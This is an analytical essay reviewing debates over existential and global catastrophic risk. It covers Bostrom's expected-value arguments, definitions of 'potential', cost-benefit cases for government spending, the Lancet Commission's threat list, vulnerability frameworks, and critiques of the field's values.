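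Bostrom then asks what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point. On the lowest estimate:

- One percentage point is 10⁻², so a millionth of it is 10⁻⁸.
- 10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

Even if humanity never travels through space or creates computer minds, a reduction in risk far too small to measure is therefore worth a hundred million lives in expectation.

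Bostrom's second example uses the highest estimate, 10⁵² lives, but gives it only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves 10⁵⁰. Reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then be worth 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom writes that it is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is 10²⁰, ten billion times less than his own inputs give. He also equates 10⁵⁴ life-years with 10⁷¹ computer operations, apparently by multiplying years by operations per second. Converting the years to seconds gives about 3 × 10⁷⁸ operations.

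Both slips make the future look smaller, so correcting them strengthens his conclusion. Still, it's a little unsettling that a number in the argument can be wrong by a factor of ten billion without changing the conclusion. With totals this large, the argument depends almost entirely on whether it is right to multiply them by tiny probabilities.

Saving a billion lives would almost certainly change existential risk somewhat, for better or worse, and Bostrom argues that this side effect would matter more than the lives themselves. On the lowest estimate of the number of future lives, changing the risk by one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point would matter as much as saving a billion people. People who find this conclusion monstrous have a reason to doubt the method, but a consistent total utilitarian would probably have to accept it.

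### Maxipok and its limits

Bostrom's maxipok rule is to make an "OK outcome" as likely as possible, where an OK outcome is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He first stated the rule in 2002 and repeated it almost unchanged in 2013.

He limits the rule to people acting out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, so it doesn't settle what someone owes to a child or a friend. He calls it "at best" a rule of thumb, because there are other moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe. It is meant to help people choose between good causes, since altruism is too scarce to use on projects that mainly make the giver feel good.

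Maxipok sounds like maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome, but the two recommend different actions. Humanity can never rule out every existential catastrophe. In the physicists' scenario of vacuum decay, for example, a bubble of destruction that started in a distant galaxy a billion years ago could arrive at any moment. The worst case of every action is therefore imminent extinction, so maximin recommends whatever would be best if the end were near, which Bostrom says means everyone should start partying. Maxipok instead ranks actions only by how likely they are to avoid existential catastrophe, regardless of how good their worst cases are.

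Maxipok can also conflict with maximising expected value. Suppose one policy gives a 95% chance of an OK outcome, and another gives a 94% chance of an OK outcome that is twice as good. Maxipok favours the first policy, although the second clearly has the higher expected value. The rule works well only if people can do much more about the chance of catastrophe than about how good the future is without one. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi dispute that this condition holds.

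This view can also be dangerous in practice. In 2002 Bostrom argued that, in an extreme case, preventing existential catastrophe could justify a preemptive strike on a country that had not attacked anyone but was developing a lethal technology without adequate regulation. By 2013 he was warning that people could use speculative risks to excuse aggression or oppressive security agencies, and that this might increase existential risk on balance.

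### Reasons that don't depend on adding up lives

Bostrom supplements his utilitarian calculations with an argument from uncertainty about value. He points out that people may be badly wrong about what is valuable, and may not yet be able to imagine the best futures. If so, they have good reason to keep their options open and leave the choice to wiser and more capable descendants. An existential catastrophe would take that choice away. This argument does not seem to require any particular theory of value, though it does require some confidence that later generations will choose well.

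He also quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who in 1989 described the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge, the arts, the hope for a more just society and people's hopes for their grandchildren. Adams thought people owe this project some loyalty. An existential catastrophe would end it or cut it drastically short.

Toby Ord developed this side of the case for a general audience in *The Precipice* (2020), which describes the loss of potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". That could mean a world without humans, one where civilisation never recovers, or one where it is stuck in a terrible form. Ord does not use technological maturity as a separate test.

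The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Ethics of existential risk* lists five moral foundations that Ord gives for reducing these risks. Two are the value of the future and the harm to people alive at the time, and the other three are less familiar.

In his argument from the past, Ord describes humanity as a partnership between generations, an idea he takes from the eighteenth-century politician and writer Edmund Burke. Each generation inherits art, science and institutions that it could not have built alone, and adds to them. A generation that let everything end would fail in its duty to the people who had handed these things down.

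His argument from virtue concerns the character of humanity as a whole. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), he compares humanity to an adolescent, strong enough to get into serious trouble but not yet wise enough to avoid it. A typical species lasts about a million years and *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so humanity is about a fifth of the way through its life. Governments rarely look more than eight years ahead, which is equivalent to a few hours in a human lifetime, and a person who risked their whole life for one afternoon would be extraordinarily imprudent.

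The argument from cosmic significance starts from the possibility that humans are the only rational beings in the universe. If they are, their extinction would leave nobody who could understand the universe or act for moral reasons. The argument is much weaker if intelligent life is common.

The argument from virtue has drawn the most detailed criticism. Kritika Maheshwari, in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of the book, doubts that humanity can have virtues. Nations and companies can act as agents because they have ways of making decisions together, but humanity as a whole has none. *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* defends the idea, arguing that humanity already shows some collective agency and that some virtues make sense only for a civilisation. Even if Maheshwari is right, Ord's comparison is useful because it shows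 how short-sighted people's combined behaviour is.

These arguments broaden the case for reducing existential risk, but they give less support for putting it first. The EA Forum entry makes this distinction. A duty to past generations does not become 10⁵² times stronger because 10⁵² people might live later, and it must be weighed against duties to people who are poor or ill now. Someone who accepts only these three arguments might reasonably treat existential risk as one serious problem among several.

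### What "potential" means

Critics can object that talk of "potential" tacitly assumes a particular ideal. Suppose humanity decided to stop developing new technology and lived contentedly on Earth for a billion years. On Bostrom's definitions, this looks like permanent stagnation and therefore an existential catastrophe. He even suggests that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might be an existential catastrophe.

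Bostrom accepts that the concept is partly evaluative, since identifying a flawed realisation requires judging what is valuable. He adds that the definition does not require an existential catastrophe to be bad. That makes it easier to call the contented billion years a catastrophe, but harder to see why anyone should follow maxipok and try to prevent existential catastrophes.

Ord's wording avoids the commitment to technology but is vaguer. Maheshwari points out that if humanity's potential is the set of all futures still open to it, it includes futures full of genocide and torture, which would hardly be a tragedy to lose. She thinks counting only the good futures easily fixes this. A harder problem comes from the philosopher James Lenman, who doubts that human history has a goal it would be tragic to miss. Whether today is humanity's childhood or its old age depends on how much longer humanity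 lasts. Maheshwari suggests Ord could reply that humanity does have a goal, to fulfil its potential, but this more or less assumes what Lenman denies.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, try to make the definition more exact by basing it on expected value. They apply it to a totalitarian regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. The regime's rise is one existential catastrophe, and losing the last hope of escape would be a second. If humanity does escape, expected value rises sharply. They call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better.

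Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tests three meanings of "potential":

- It might mean the value of the best future that is still possible. But almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown leaves the best possible future exactly as good as before, so on this reading no potential has been lost.
- It might mean the value to be expected if humanity acts as well as it can from now on. This leaves out many of the cases people worry about, such as permanent dictatorship, which are dangerous precisely because humanity will probably not act well.
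- It might mean expected value, taking all the probabilities into account. Greaves thinks this is the best reading, and it makes the definition equivalent to one that never mentions potential.

Her preferred test compares an event with immediate, painless extinction. An event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

*E*(now) − *E*(*C*) > *α* × (*E*(now) − *E*(extinction)),

where *E* is the expected value of the future in each case and *α* is a large fraction. She suggests 90%, though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Suppose the future is now worth 100 in expectation and extinction is worth 0. A dictatorship takes over that has a 99% chance of lasting, in which case the future is worth 5, and a 1% chance of falling, in which case it is worth 100 again. Expected value drops to about 6. The loss of 94 passes the test at either threshold.

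If the dictatorship were secretly impossible to overthrow and people found this out years later, they would sharply lower their estimate of the future. A test that used probabilities carelessly would therefore count the discovery itself as an existential catastrophe. Greaves avoids this by asking what an event would cause, rather than what it would be evidence for, so the test counts the takeover that did the damage and not the later discovery of it.

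Her test also covers some strange cases. If a sadist created an astronomical number of people, tortured them all and then died, the loss could be as large as that from extinction, even though life afterwards returned to normal. Requiring the loss to be permanent, as Bostrom did from the start, would exclude this case.

Greaves makes the role of probability much clearer, but her test still depends on a judgement about what is valuable. It also assumes that early extinction would be enormously bad, and she accepts that people who disagree would need a different benchmark. Someone who thinks a quiet billion years on Earth would be nearly as good as settling the galaxies can use the same test, but will count fewer events as existential catastrophes than Bostrom does.

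## The view that harm to people alive now is reason enough

Five billion deaths would be a disaster even to someone who did not care about the distant future. Several writers think this gives governments reason enough to spend far more on preventing large catastrophes, without counting the possible future people in Bostrom's argument. They mostly rely on cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use to judge safety and pollution rules.

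### Posner's method

Richard Posner, an American federal judge and legal scholar, made this case in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. To illustrate the basic idea in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), he supposed that a tsunami as bad as the Indian Ocean disaster of 2004 strikes once a century and kills 250,000 people, an average of 2,500 a year. Sirens and public education would probably cost less than the losses they prevented. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places the yearly cost would exceed the yearly benefit.

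When nobody knows the probability of a disaster, Posner runs the calculation backwards. He divides yearly spending on prevention by the cost of the disaster, which gives the annual probability at which spending would equal the expected loss. If the best estimate of the true probability is much higher, the government is probably spending too little. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of the book, goes through Posner's figures for an asteroid two kilometres across:

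- Spending on the asteroid risk was about $4 million a year.
- The impact might kill 1.5 billion people. At $2 million per life, that is a loss of $3 quadrillion.
- $4 million ÷ $3 quadrillion is roughly 1 in 750 million.
- The estimated annual probability of such an impact was 1 in 250,000, about 3,000 times higher.

Parson found this persuasive, although it doesn't show what the extra money should buy. He was more critical of the general method. If no available measure can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on prevention is zero, whatever the ratio, and a small budget may be enough for a risk that is cheap to remove.

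Posner also cut the value of a life to $50,000 for probabilities below one in a million, so he priced an asteroid that kills everyone at $600 trillion, a fifth of his figure for the one that kills 1.5 billion. Parson saw no good reason for the cut, and dropping it would strengthen Posner's conclusion. Posner did count some future lives in the $600 trillion, by doubling the death toll. But this added only six billion lives, compared with 10¹⁶ in Bostrom's lowest estimate.

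The method is less helpful when the main inputs are guesses. Some people feared that collisions in a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York, might convert the Earth into a small ball of exotic matter. Posner assumed an annual probability of 1 in 10 million. Over ten years this gave an expected loss of about $500 million, enough to turn the project's net benefit of $400 million into a net loss. Parson points out that with a European team's upper bound of 1 in 500 million, the expected loss falls to $10 million and the accelerator is worth running.

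### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply ordinary American cost-benefit rules to a programme of prevention. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, a far higher threshold than most researchers use. Starting from Ord's estimates for the next century, they combine a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if it is constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

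Their programme includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the probability of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

To put a price on this, they use the value of a statistical life. Suppose people will each pay $700 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand of them would together pay $7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and $7 million was the bottom of its range. Shulman and Thornley use the lower number:

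- A global catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
- 0.055% of 330 million Americans is 181,500 lives.
- 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost, counting only Americans. Those already alive would receive about 80% of the life-years saved, and their share alone is worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley chose these inputs cautiously. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely, which would raise the ratio above 5. Also using the department's main value for a life and a 3% discount rate would raise it above 20.

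The weakest input is the estimate of the programme's effect. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and to consider whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think it plausibly would, but they have no measurements to support this. On their cautious inputs, the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, which is about a thirtieth of the decade's risk if that risk is 1.85%. If the risk is only 0.05%, the programme would fail the cost-benefit test even if it removed the risk entirely. So the argument works only if the risk is fairly high, though it doesn't depend on any view about the far future.

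They have a stronger case for the pandemic measures, because it doesn't depend on estimating the probability of something unprecedented. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of another pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. Pandemics on that scale have come about once a century, so the programme would have to prevent one in five to achieve that reduction.

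Economists disagree about how well cost-benefit analysis handles catastrophic risks. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, in work summarised by the American Economic Association, argue that the conventional method can fail when several catastrophes threaten at once. Each risk affects how much people would pay to avoid the others, so judging projects one at a time can mislead. In a lecture that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May, the minister Andrew Leigh accepted that nobody can give extinction a probability the way an insurer would. He still thought that abandoning cost-benefit analysis would remove a disciplined way to weigh the size of the loss.

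### Persuading people who don't care about the far future

Before Shulman and Thornley asked what governments should fund, Seth Baum had asked what would get people to act. In *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, Baum (2015) points out that many people are not moved by the far future, and that some care only about themselves and their communities. But he thinks people can do a lot to prevent global catastrophes without appealing to benefits thousands or millions of years away. For example, a city might pay for disease monitoring because of next winter's influenza, and the same system might catch an engineered virus.

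In a summary of the paper, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020) accepts that some actions require such large sacrifices that only people convinced by the far-future argument will take them. It also suggests using the far future as inspiration, since some people are moved by the number of later generations or by how good their lives could be.

Survey evidence that Shulman and Thornley cite gives this some support. When respondents compared extinction with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, 23% judged extinction uniquely bad, as Parfit did. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. However, people who gave this answer in a survey might still not accept higher taxes.

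### How much spending each view supports

Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument can welcome all this and still reply that cost-benefit analysis supports far too little spending. Lowering the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points saves at least five million people worldwide in expectation. Suppose only a hundredth of that reduction is in the risk of extinction. On Bostrom's lowest estimate of future lives, that hundredth is worth 10¹¹ lives, or 20,000 times as many. At $7 million each, those lives would justify spending thousands of times what the world produces in a year.

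Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should not use the longtermist argument. A government that took it literally might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky research, or seal trained colonists underground to rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe. To fund this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care, and voters would soon remove it from office.

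They also think that such a government would reduce existential risk by only a little more than one guided by cost-benefit analysis, because the most effective measures pass a cost-benefit test anyway. Each additional measure also tends to reduce the risk by less, since earlier ones have already lowered it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research halves the first chance and better monitoring halves the second. Whichever measure is adopted first reduces the total risk by half a percentage point, and the other then reduces it by a quarter of a point.

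This is plausible, but they don't estimate the gap that would remain, and a longtermist would think even a small gap important. Their case for compromise is stronger. Voters who fear that longtermists would sacrifice them for distant descendants may refuse to cooperate at all, which would leave both sides worse off.

Under the compromise, governments could still fund projects that do little for people alive today, such as refuges where survivors could shelter during a catastrophe. Governments can count what citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments, and if Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for such projects, that would provide $1.65 billion annually. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more. One doubt about the strategy is that officials take cost-benefit tests seriously but many voters find them boring, and may respond better to appeals to what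 they owe their grandchildren.

### Official assessments

The United States Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022, as part of the annual defence bill. An earlier version, which Shulman and Thornley describe, would have required the President to set up a committee of agencies and send Congress a detailed assessment of the risks. The final law assigned the assessment to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal disaster agency, and called for expert estimates covering the next 30 years. Most Americans can expect to live through much of that period, so Congress could order the work without taking a position on the far future.

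The research organisation RAND produced the assessment in 2024. It covered AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND's researchers concluded that the overall risk had been increasing and would probably keep increasing over the next decade.

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of experts convened by the journal, looked further ahead and had a broader scope in its report, launched in Berlin in October 2026. It measured harm in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), the years of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the Commission compared plausible best and worst scenarios for each threat over the period 2025 to 2100. The difference between them is the harm that policy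 might avoid.

Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, lists the 17 threats that the Commission selected. It gave two of them "extinction potential" before 2100, while judging the probability low: malicious AI, including its use to create biological weapons, and nuclear war followed by famine. Each of the other 15 could account for more than a billion avoidable DALYs, about twice the toll of COVID-19:

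- Diseases and personal health: antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, high alcohol use, high blood pressure, natural pandemics, obesity, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing.
- Social and environmental conditions: air pollution, climate change, the collapse of international health aid, conventional war, income inequality and low educational attainment.

Obesity, which here includes poor diet and inactivity, has the largest avoidable burden at 23.1 billion DALYs. The totals cannot be added together, because one person can suffer from several of these problems.

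The Commission had no past extinctions to model and relied on expert judgement. Anderson's *Is The World Ending?* (2026) traces the Commission's figures for AI to a 2022 forecasting tournament. Forecasters with strong records gave a 0.4% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and AI specialists gave 3%.

It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are very unlikely to cause extinction this century. It also left out mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life) because nobody has made any and the Commission thought it was too early to quantify the danger. The second reason is a little inconsistent, since an AI able to kill everyone has no track record either.

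### What a count to 2100 misses

With a cut-off in 2100, rare dangers count for very little. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth every 50 to 100 million years, so the chance of an impact in the Commission's 75 years is about one in a million. Over the billion years in Bostrom's lowest estimate, there would be ten to twenty. The cut-off also leaves out the later harm from slow dangers, such as climate breakdown, which the science writer Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn*, describes as a real extinction risk in later centuries.

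The unit of measurement matters as much as the date. If extinction deprived eight billion people of an average of 40 healthy years each, the loss would be 320 billion DALYs. Multiplying that by the forecasters' probability of 0.4% gives an expected loss of about 1.3 billion DALYs, while the specialists' 3% gives about 10 billion. The Commission compares best and worst scenarios instead, but by this rough estimate the expected harm from extinction caused by AI is smaller than the avoidable harm from obesity. The Commission avoids ranking them that way by putting the two extinction threats in a separate tier.

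DALYs count healthy years lost by people who live, so someone who is never born loses none. Dockrill reports that better education reduces the projected burden partly by slowing population growth. By the same arithmetic, extinction would add an enormous number of DALYs when everyone died and none afterwards. A war that killed everyone would score only about 1% worse than one that killed 99%, which is nearly the opposite of Parfit's judgement. A permanent dictatorship that kept its subjects healthy would add very few DALYs. Moving the cut-off to 2200 would include more of the harm from slow dangers, but it still wouldn't count anyone whose birth a catastrophe prevented.

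## The view that social vulnerability and public consent come first

Shulman and Thornley estimated the chances of a few named disasters, and the Lancet Commission compared 17 threats. Some researchers think lists like these miss much of the danger because they don't explain why one society survives a shock that destroys another. Several of these researchers also object that a small group with unusual ideals has decided what counts as an existential catastrophe without consulting anyone else.

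### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

An earthquake in an empty desert kills nobody, while a weaker one under a badly built city can kill thousands. Disaster researchers therefore separate the event from the conditions that make it deadly. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply the same idea to existential risk, in a paper that first appeared in 2018:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

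The hazard is the outside source of harm, in this case the earthquake. Vulnerability means the weaknesses within a society that make it more likely to succumb, such as houses that collapse when the ground shakes. Exposure is the contact between hazard and vulnerability, as when a city stands in an earthquake zone. Because the factors multiply, halving any one halves the risk. Nobody has a unit for vulnerability, though, so the equation is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation.

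Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise:

- Ontological vulnerabilities come with being human. People need food, water and air more or less without interruption.
- Passive vulnerabilities come from failing to act. Governments invest too little in refuges where people could survive a global catastrophe.
- Active vulnerabilities are side effects of things people do. Farmers around the world grow the same few staple crops, so one engineered crop disease could ruin harvests everywhere.
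- Intentional vulnerabilities are ones that somebody keeps on purpose. American nuclear doctrine allows a launch on the strength of a warning system that can be wrong. This makes accidental war more likely, but it also strengthens deterrence. As the theorist Kenneth Boulding observed, weapons with no chance of going off would not deter anybody.

Liu and colleagues divide exposure in much the same way. After Hurricane Katrina, the American government spent billions on rebuilding New Orleans, knowing that the city would remain unsafe even with better defences. People had reasons of culture, history and identity for going back. Liu and colleagues think governments at every level make similar choices.

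"Governing Boring Apocalypses" describes slow collapses with interacting causes, in which no single event looks large enough to cause an existential catastrophe. It warns that success against a spectacular hazard could create false confidence, since a world that had ruled out nuclear war might still succumb to social strife or failing ecosystems a few decades later. A remedy can also create a new weakness. For example, surveillance that could catch someone engineering a virus also helps a dictator find opponents.

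The boundaries between the categories are rather unclear. Liu and colleagues classify misaligned AI as an intentional vulnerability and AI in general as an indirect exposure, although most people would call both hazards. They also accept that vulnerability hardly matters for some dangers, such as a physics experiment that makes this part of space uninhabitable. Even so, the approach has spread. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2020) used COVID-19 to test and refine it, and *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 report in which the United Nations disaster office combined the same three factors.

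### One eruption, two schemes

Suppose a supervolcano throws out a thousand cubic kilometres of rock and ash. A list of hazards would give the frequency of such eruptions and perhaps a death toll. The obvious response would be to stop the eruption, which nobody can do. Dividing up the risk produces more options:

| Part of the risk | In this eruption | What people could do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
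| Hazard | Particles high in the atmosphere block sunlight for years | Almost nothing |
| Ontological vulnerability | People must eat every day | Almost nothing |
| Passive vulnerability | There is no warning system for supervolcanoes and little investment in emergency foods | Pay for both |
| Active vulnerability | Diets depend on a few crops and on world markets | Grow a wider range of crops and plan for a breakdown in trade |
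| Exposure | Everyone lives on a planet with supervolcanoes, and shared energy and trade networks carry failures between regions | Build local backups |

The 2018 scheme in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024) classifies risks by the critical system that fails, the way the harm spreads and the failure to prevent it. A system is critical if disturbing it past a certain point could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. These systems range from basic physical conditions, through cells and organs, to ecosystems and technologies such as modern health care. Harm can spread through air and water, through human networks such as air travel and the internet, or by copying itself, as viruses and computer worms do.

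The eruption blocks sunlight, which stops plants from growing and causes the food system to fail. Winds carry the particles around the world, and trade may spread the shortage further if exporters start keeping their grain. Efforts to limit the harm could fail at several levels: officials may think only a few years ahead, agencies may have no budget for emergency food, and governments may disagree about who should pay.

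Avin and colleagues placed eight scenarios and six protective measures on a grid of critical systems and means of spread. Deflecting asteroids addresses only one of the disasters that block sunlight, whereas producing food without photosynthesis would help after an asteroid impact, an eruption or a nuclear war. They add that a measure that helps against several dangers isn't automatically a priority, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each danger also matter.

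The third part of the scheme separates disasters that look identical on a list of hazards. The same virus might start a pandemic because nobody was monitoring livestock, or because it escaped from a laboratory. Better veterinary checks would prevent the first outbreak, and better laboratory staffing and inspection would prevent the second. Avin and colleagues also mention the nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, where the same authorities were supposed to both supervise the nuclear industry and promote it. The hazard was an earthquake and tsunami, but this conflict of interest had weakened the precautions.

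### Inequality and the fall of states

Avin and colleagues suggest that past collapses could help identify critical systems, and give the example of Easter Island, where people supposedly felled palms for canoes until their food supply failed. The geographer Jared Diamond made a version of this story famous, but other researchers have since debunked it, as Wismayer notes in *Humanity’s Endgame*, a profile of the Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp. Kemp objects to theories of collapse that rest on a few hand-picked cases, often from islands.

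For *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp compiled a dataset of states from the past five thousand years. Wismayer puts the number at 300, the Irish Times review (2025) mentions 324 case studies, and Penguin's page for the book (2025) mentions more than 440 "societal lifespans", so they may be counting different things. States lasted 326 years on average and the largest only 155, according to figures quoted in the Kirkus review. Kemp told Wismayer that a state's risk of ending seems to rise for its first 200 years and then stays high.

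Kemp calls a society a "Goliath" if one group dominates the rest through its ability to inflict violence. He thinks Goliaths grow out of three conditions: wealth that rulers can see, store and seize, such as grain; weapons that a few people can monopolise, such as bronze swords when metal was scarce; and land that people can't easily leave.

His explanation of collapse starts with inequality. Elites compete for status, take more from everyone else and gain control of the institutions that might restrain them. When a drought, disease or invasion comes, the rulers mainly try to keep power, and people who no longer believe they share a common interest don't cooperate to save the state. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the drought is the hazard and inequality is the vulnerability.

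One of Kemp's cases is Çatalhöyük, a settlement that arose in what is now Turkey about 9,000 years ago. For roughly a thousand years its houses were similar in size, and men and women ate the same food and did the same work. Then house sizes diverged and communal activity declined. Economists estimate that the town's Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, doubled within three centuries. A few centuries later the inhabitants had abandoned the town.

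Kemp also argues that ordinary people often did better after a collapse. By the end of the Western Roman Empire, people in its territory were eight centimetres shorter than expected from earlier trends, and heights around the Mediterranean rose again after Rome declined. In Somalia, he says, maternal mortality fell by 30% and extreme poverty by 20% in the decade after the government collapsed in 1991. A comparison with neighbouring countries over the same decade would make the Somali figures more convincing.

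Reviewers have mostly admired the history and disliked the remedies. The Irish Times reviewer called Kemp's proposals "far too vague to inspire much confidence" and found the book a little overconfident. In *Goliath's Curse* (2026), Resilience's reviewer thinks the book fails to identify a way forward. This is a bit harsh, since Kemp proposes citizen juries, charges on companies for the damage they cause and a $10 million limit on personal wealth. But he lacks a convincing account of how to get powerful states to adopt any of this. Peace Magazine's review, also titled *Goliath's Curse* (2026), mentions a limitation that Kemp recognises: 99.99% of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the historical record.

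The evidence on inequality has another weakness. The historian Walter Scheidel argues that inequality within countries keeps rising until a plague, revolution, great war or state collapse reduces it, and Carla Zoe Cremer and Kemp call his evidence compelling in *Democratising Risk* (2024). But if inequality nearly always rises, it will nearly always be high before a collapse, whether or not it was the cause. A better test would compare unequal states that fell with equally unequal ones that survived a similar drought or plague.

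For existential risk, the larger gap is that Kemp doesn't show a collapse would be permanent. In his own history, new Goliaths kept replacing the old ones and were usually stronger. The Black Death killed as much as half of Europe's population, and the survivors ended up in a more equal economy. Kemp thinks the next collapse would be much worse because societies are now connected worldwide and have nuclear weapons. He compares modern civilisation to a ladder whose rungs break off behind the climber. These are good reasons to expect a worse collapse, but they don't show what would prevent recovery for the next hundred thousand years.

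Liu and colleagues have the same problem. They explain how a small shock might spread through a fragile world, and point out that civilisations which once rose and fell separately have now merged. They say much less about the last step, from worldwide collapse to extinction or permanent loss. Without that step, the systemic approach supports claims about global catastrophic risk better than claims about existential risk.

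Cremer and Kemp think researchers should ask how much a process such as climate change adds to the overall chance of extinction, including by making other disasters worse, rather than whether a single hazard could kill everyone. They also complain that researchers give speculative dangers priority because it is easier to tell a complete story about them, even though the story of how AI would cause extinction also has gaps. This complaint seems fair, and it leaves both approaches with missing steps, though in different places.

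### Whose idea of catastrophe?

*Democratising Risk* mainly criticises the field's values. Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's founding ideas form a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should be the main concern in today's most important decisions. Someone who accepts all three will see a technologically advanced future full of happy posthumans as the main goal, and failure to reach it as the main catastrophe to avoid.

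To show how influential this approach is, Cremer and Kemp compare the 1,046 citations that Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had between them by May 2021 with the 24 for Liu and colleagues' paper. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, and one of Bostrom's papers was published sixteen years before Liu and colleagues' paper. Jehn and colleagues' map of the literature suggests that the approach is less dominant, since the founding texts and transhumanism account for only two of its ten clusters. Cremer and Kemp say they are describing an "ideal type" that few authors fit completely. Their description fits the field's most famous books better than its ordinary research papers.

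Cremer and Kemp think few people share these values. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that neither figure shows the ideas are wrong, and nobody knows how many members of the public would agree with those ideas. They argue that when moral theories are this uncertain, relying on one unpopular combination is reckless.

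Cremer and Kemp's main example is the definition of existential risk. Bostrom's version covers both a quiet billion years on Earth without much new technology and near-term extinction in a nuclear war, and they say this treats the two as morally equivalent. That is not quite right, since two events in the same category can differ greatly in how bad they are. But if the alternative is 10⁵² future lives, the 10¹⁶ lives of the quiet billion years make almost no difference to the calculation, so in practice it rates that outcome as almost as bad as extinction.

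Ord tries to avoid this problem by leaving "potential" open. He wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a very low level first, and then to work out together what its potential is, in a period he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't protect their potential before they know what it includes. People who see humanity's future in overcoming biological limits will regard a slowdown in technology as a threat, while others will see it as protection. Cremer and Kemp concede that nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction or a nuclear winter, but they argue that beyond such cases, choosing which risks to reduce already means choosing between values.

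They are also uneasy about who funds the field. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker founded by two billionaires, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Adrian Kent had raised a similar worry about particle physics in 2000. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objected that the scientists whom laboratories happened to consult were deciding how much risk of catastrophe everyone should accept, and that their standards might not match general opinion.

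One reply is that many people in the field aren't utilitarians. Ord appeals to duties to past generations and to humanity's character, and the third wave of researchers shares no ethical theory. Cremer and Kemp answer that such reasons support preventing extinction but not strong longtermism. They are largely right, but their answer also limits their criticism. A researcher who works on pandemics because pandemics kill people doesn't need the techno-utopian approach, so objections to that approach don't count against the researcher's work.

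### Asking the public

Cremer and Kemp's first proposal is to separate the questions that the term "existential risk" combines. Scientists could study what causes global catastrophes and what could cause extinction, while philosophers debate whether extinction is bad and what sort of society is worth having. The present vocabulary does cause confusion. Journalists regularly report Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of human extinction, although it covers every kind of existential catastrophe.

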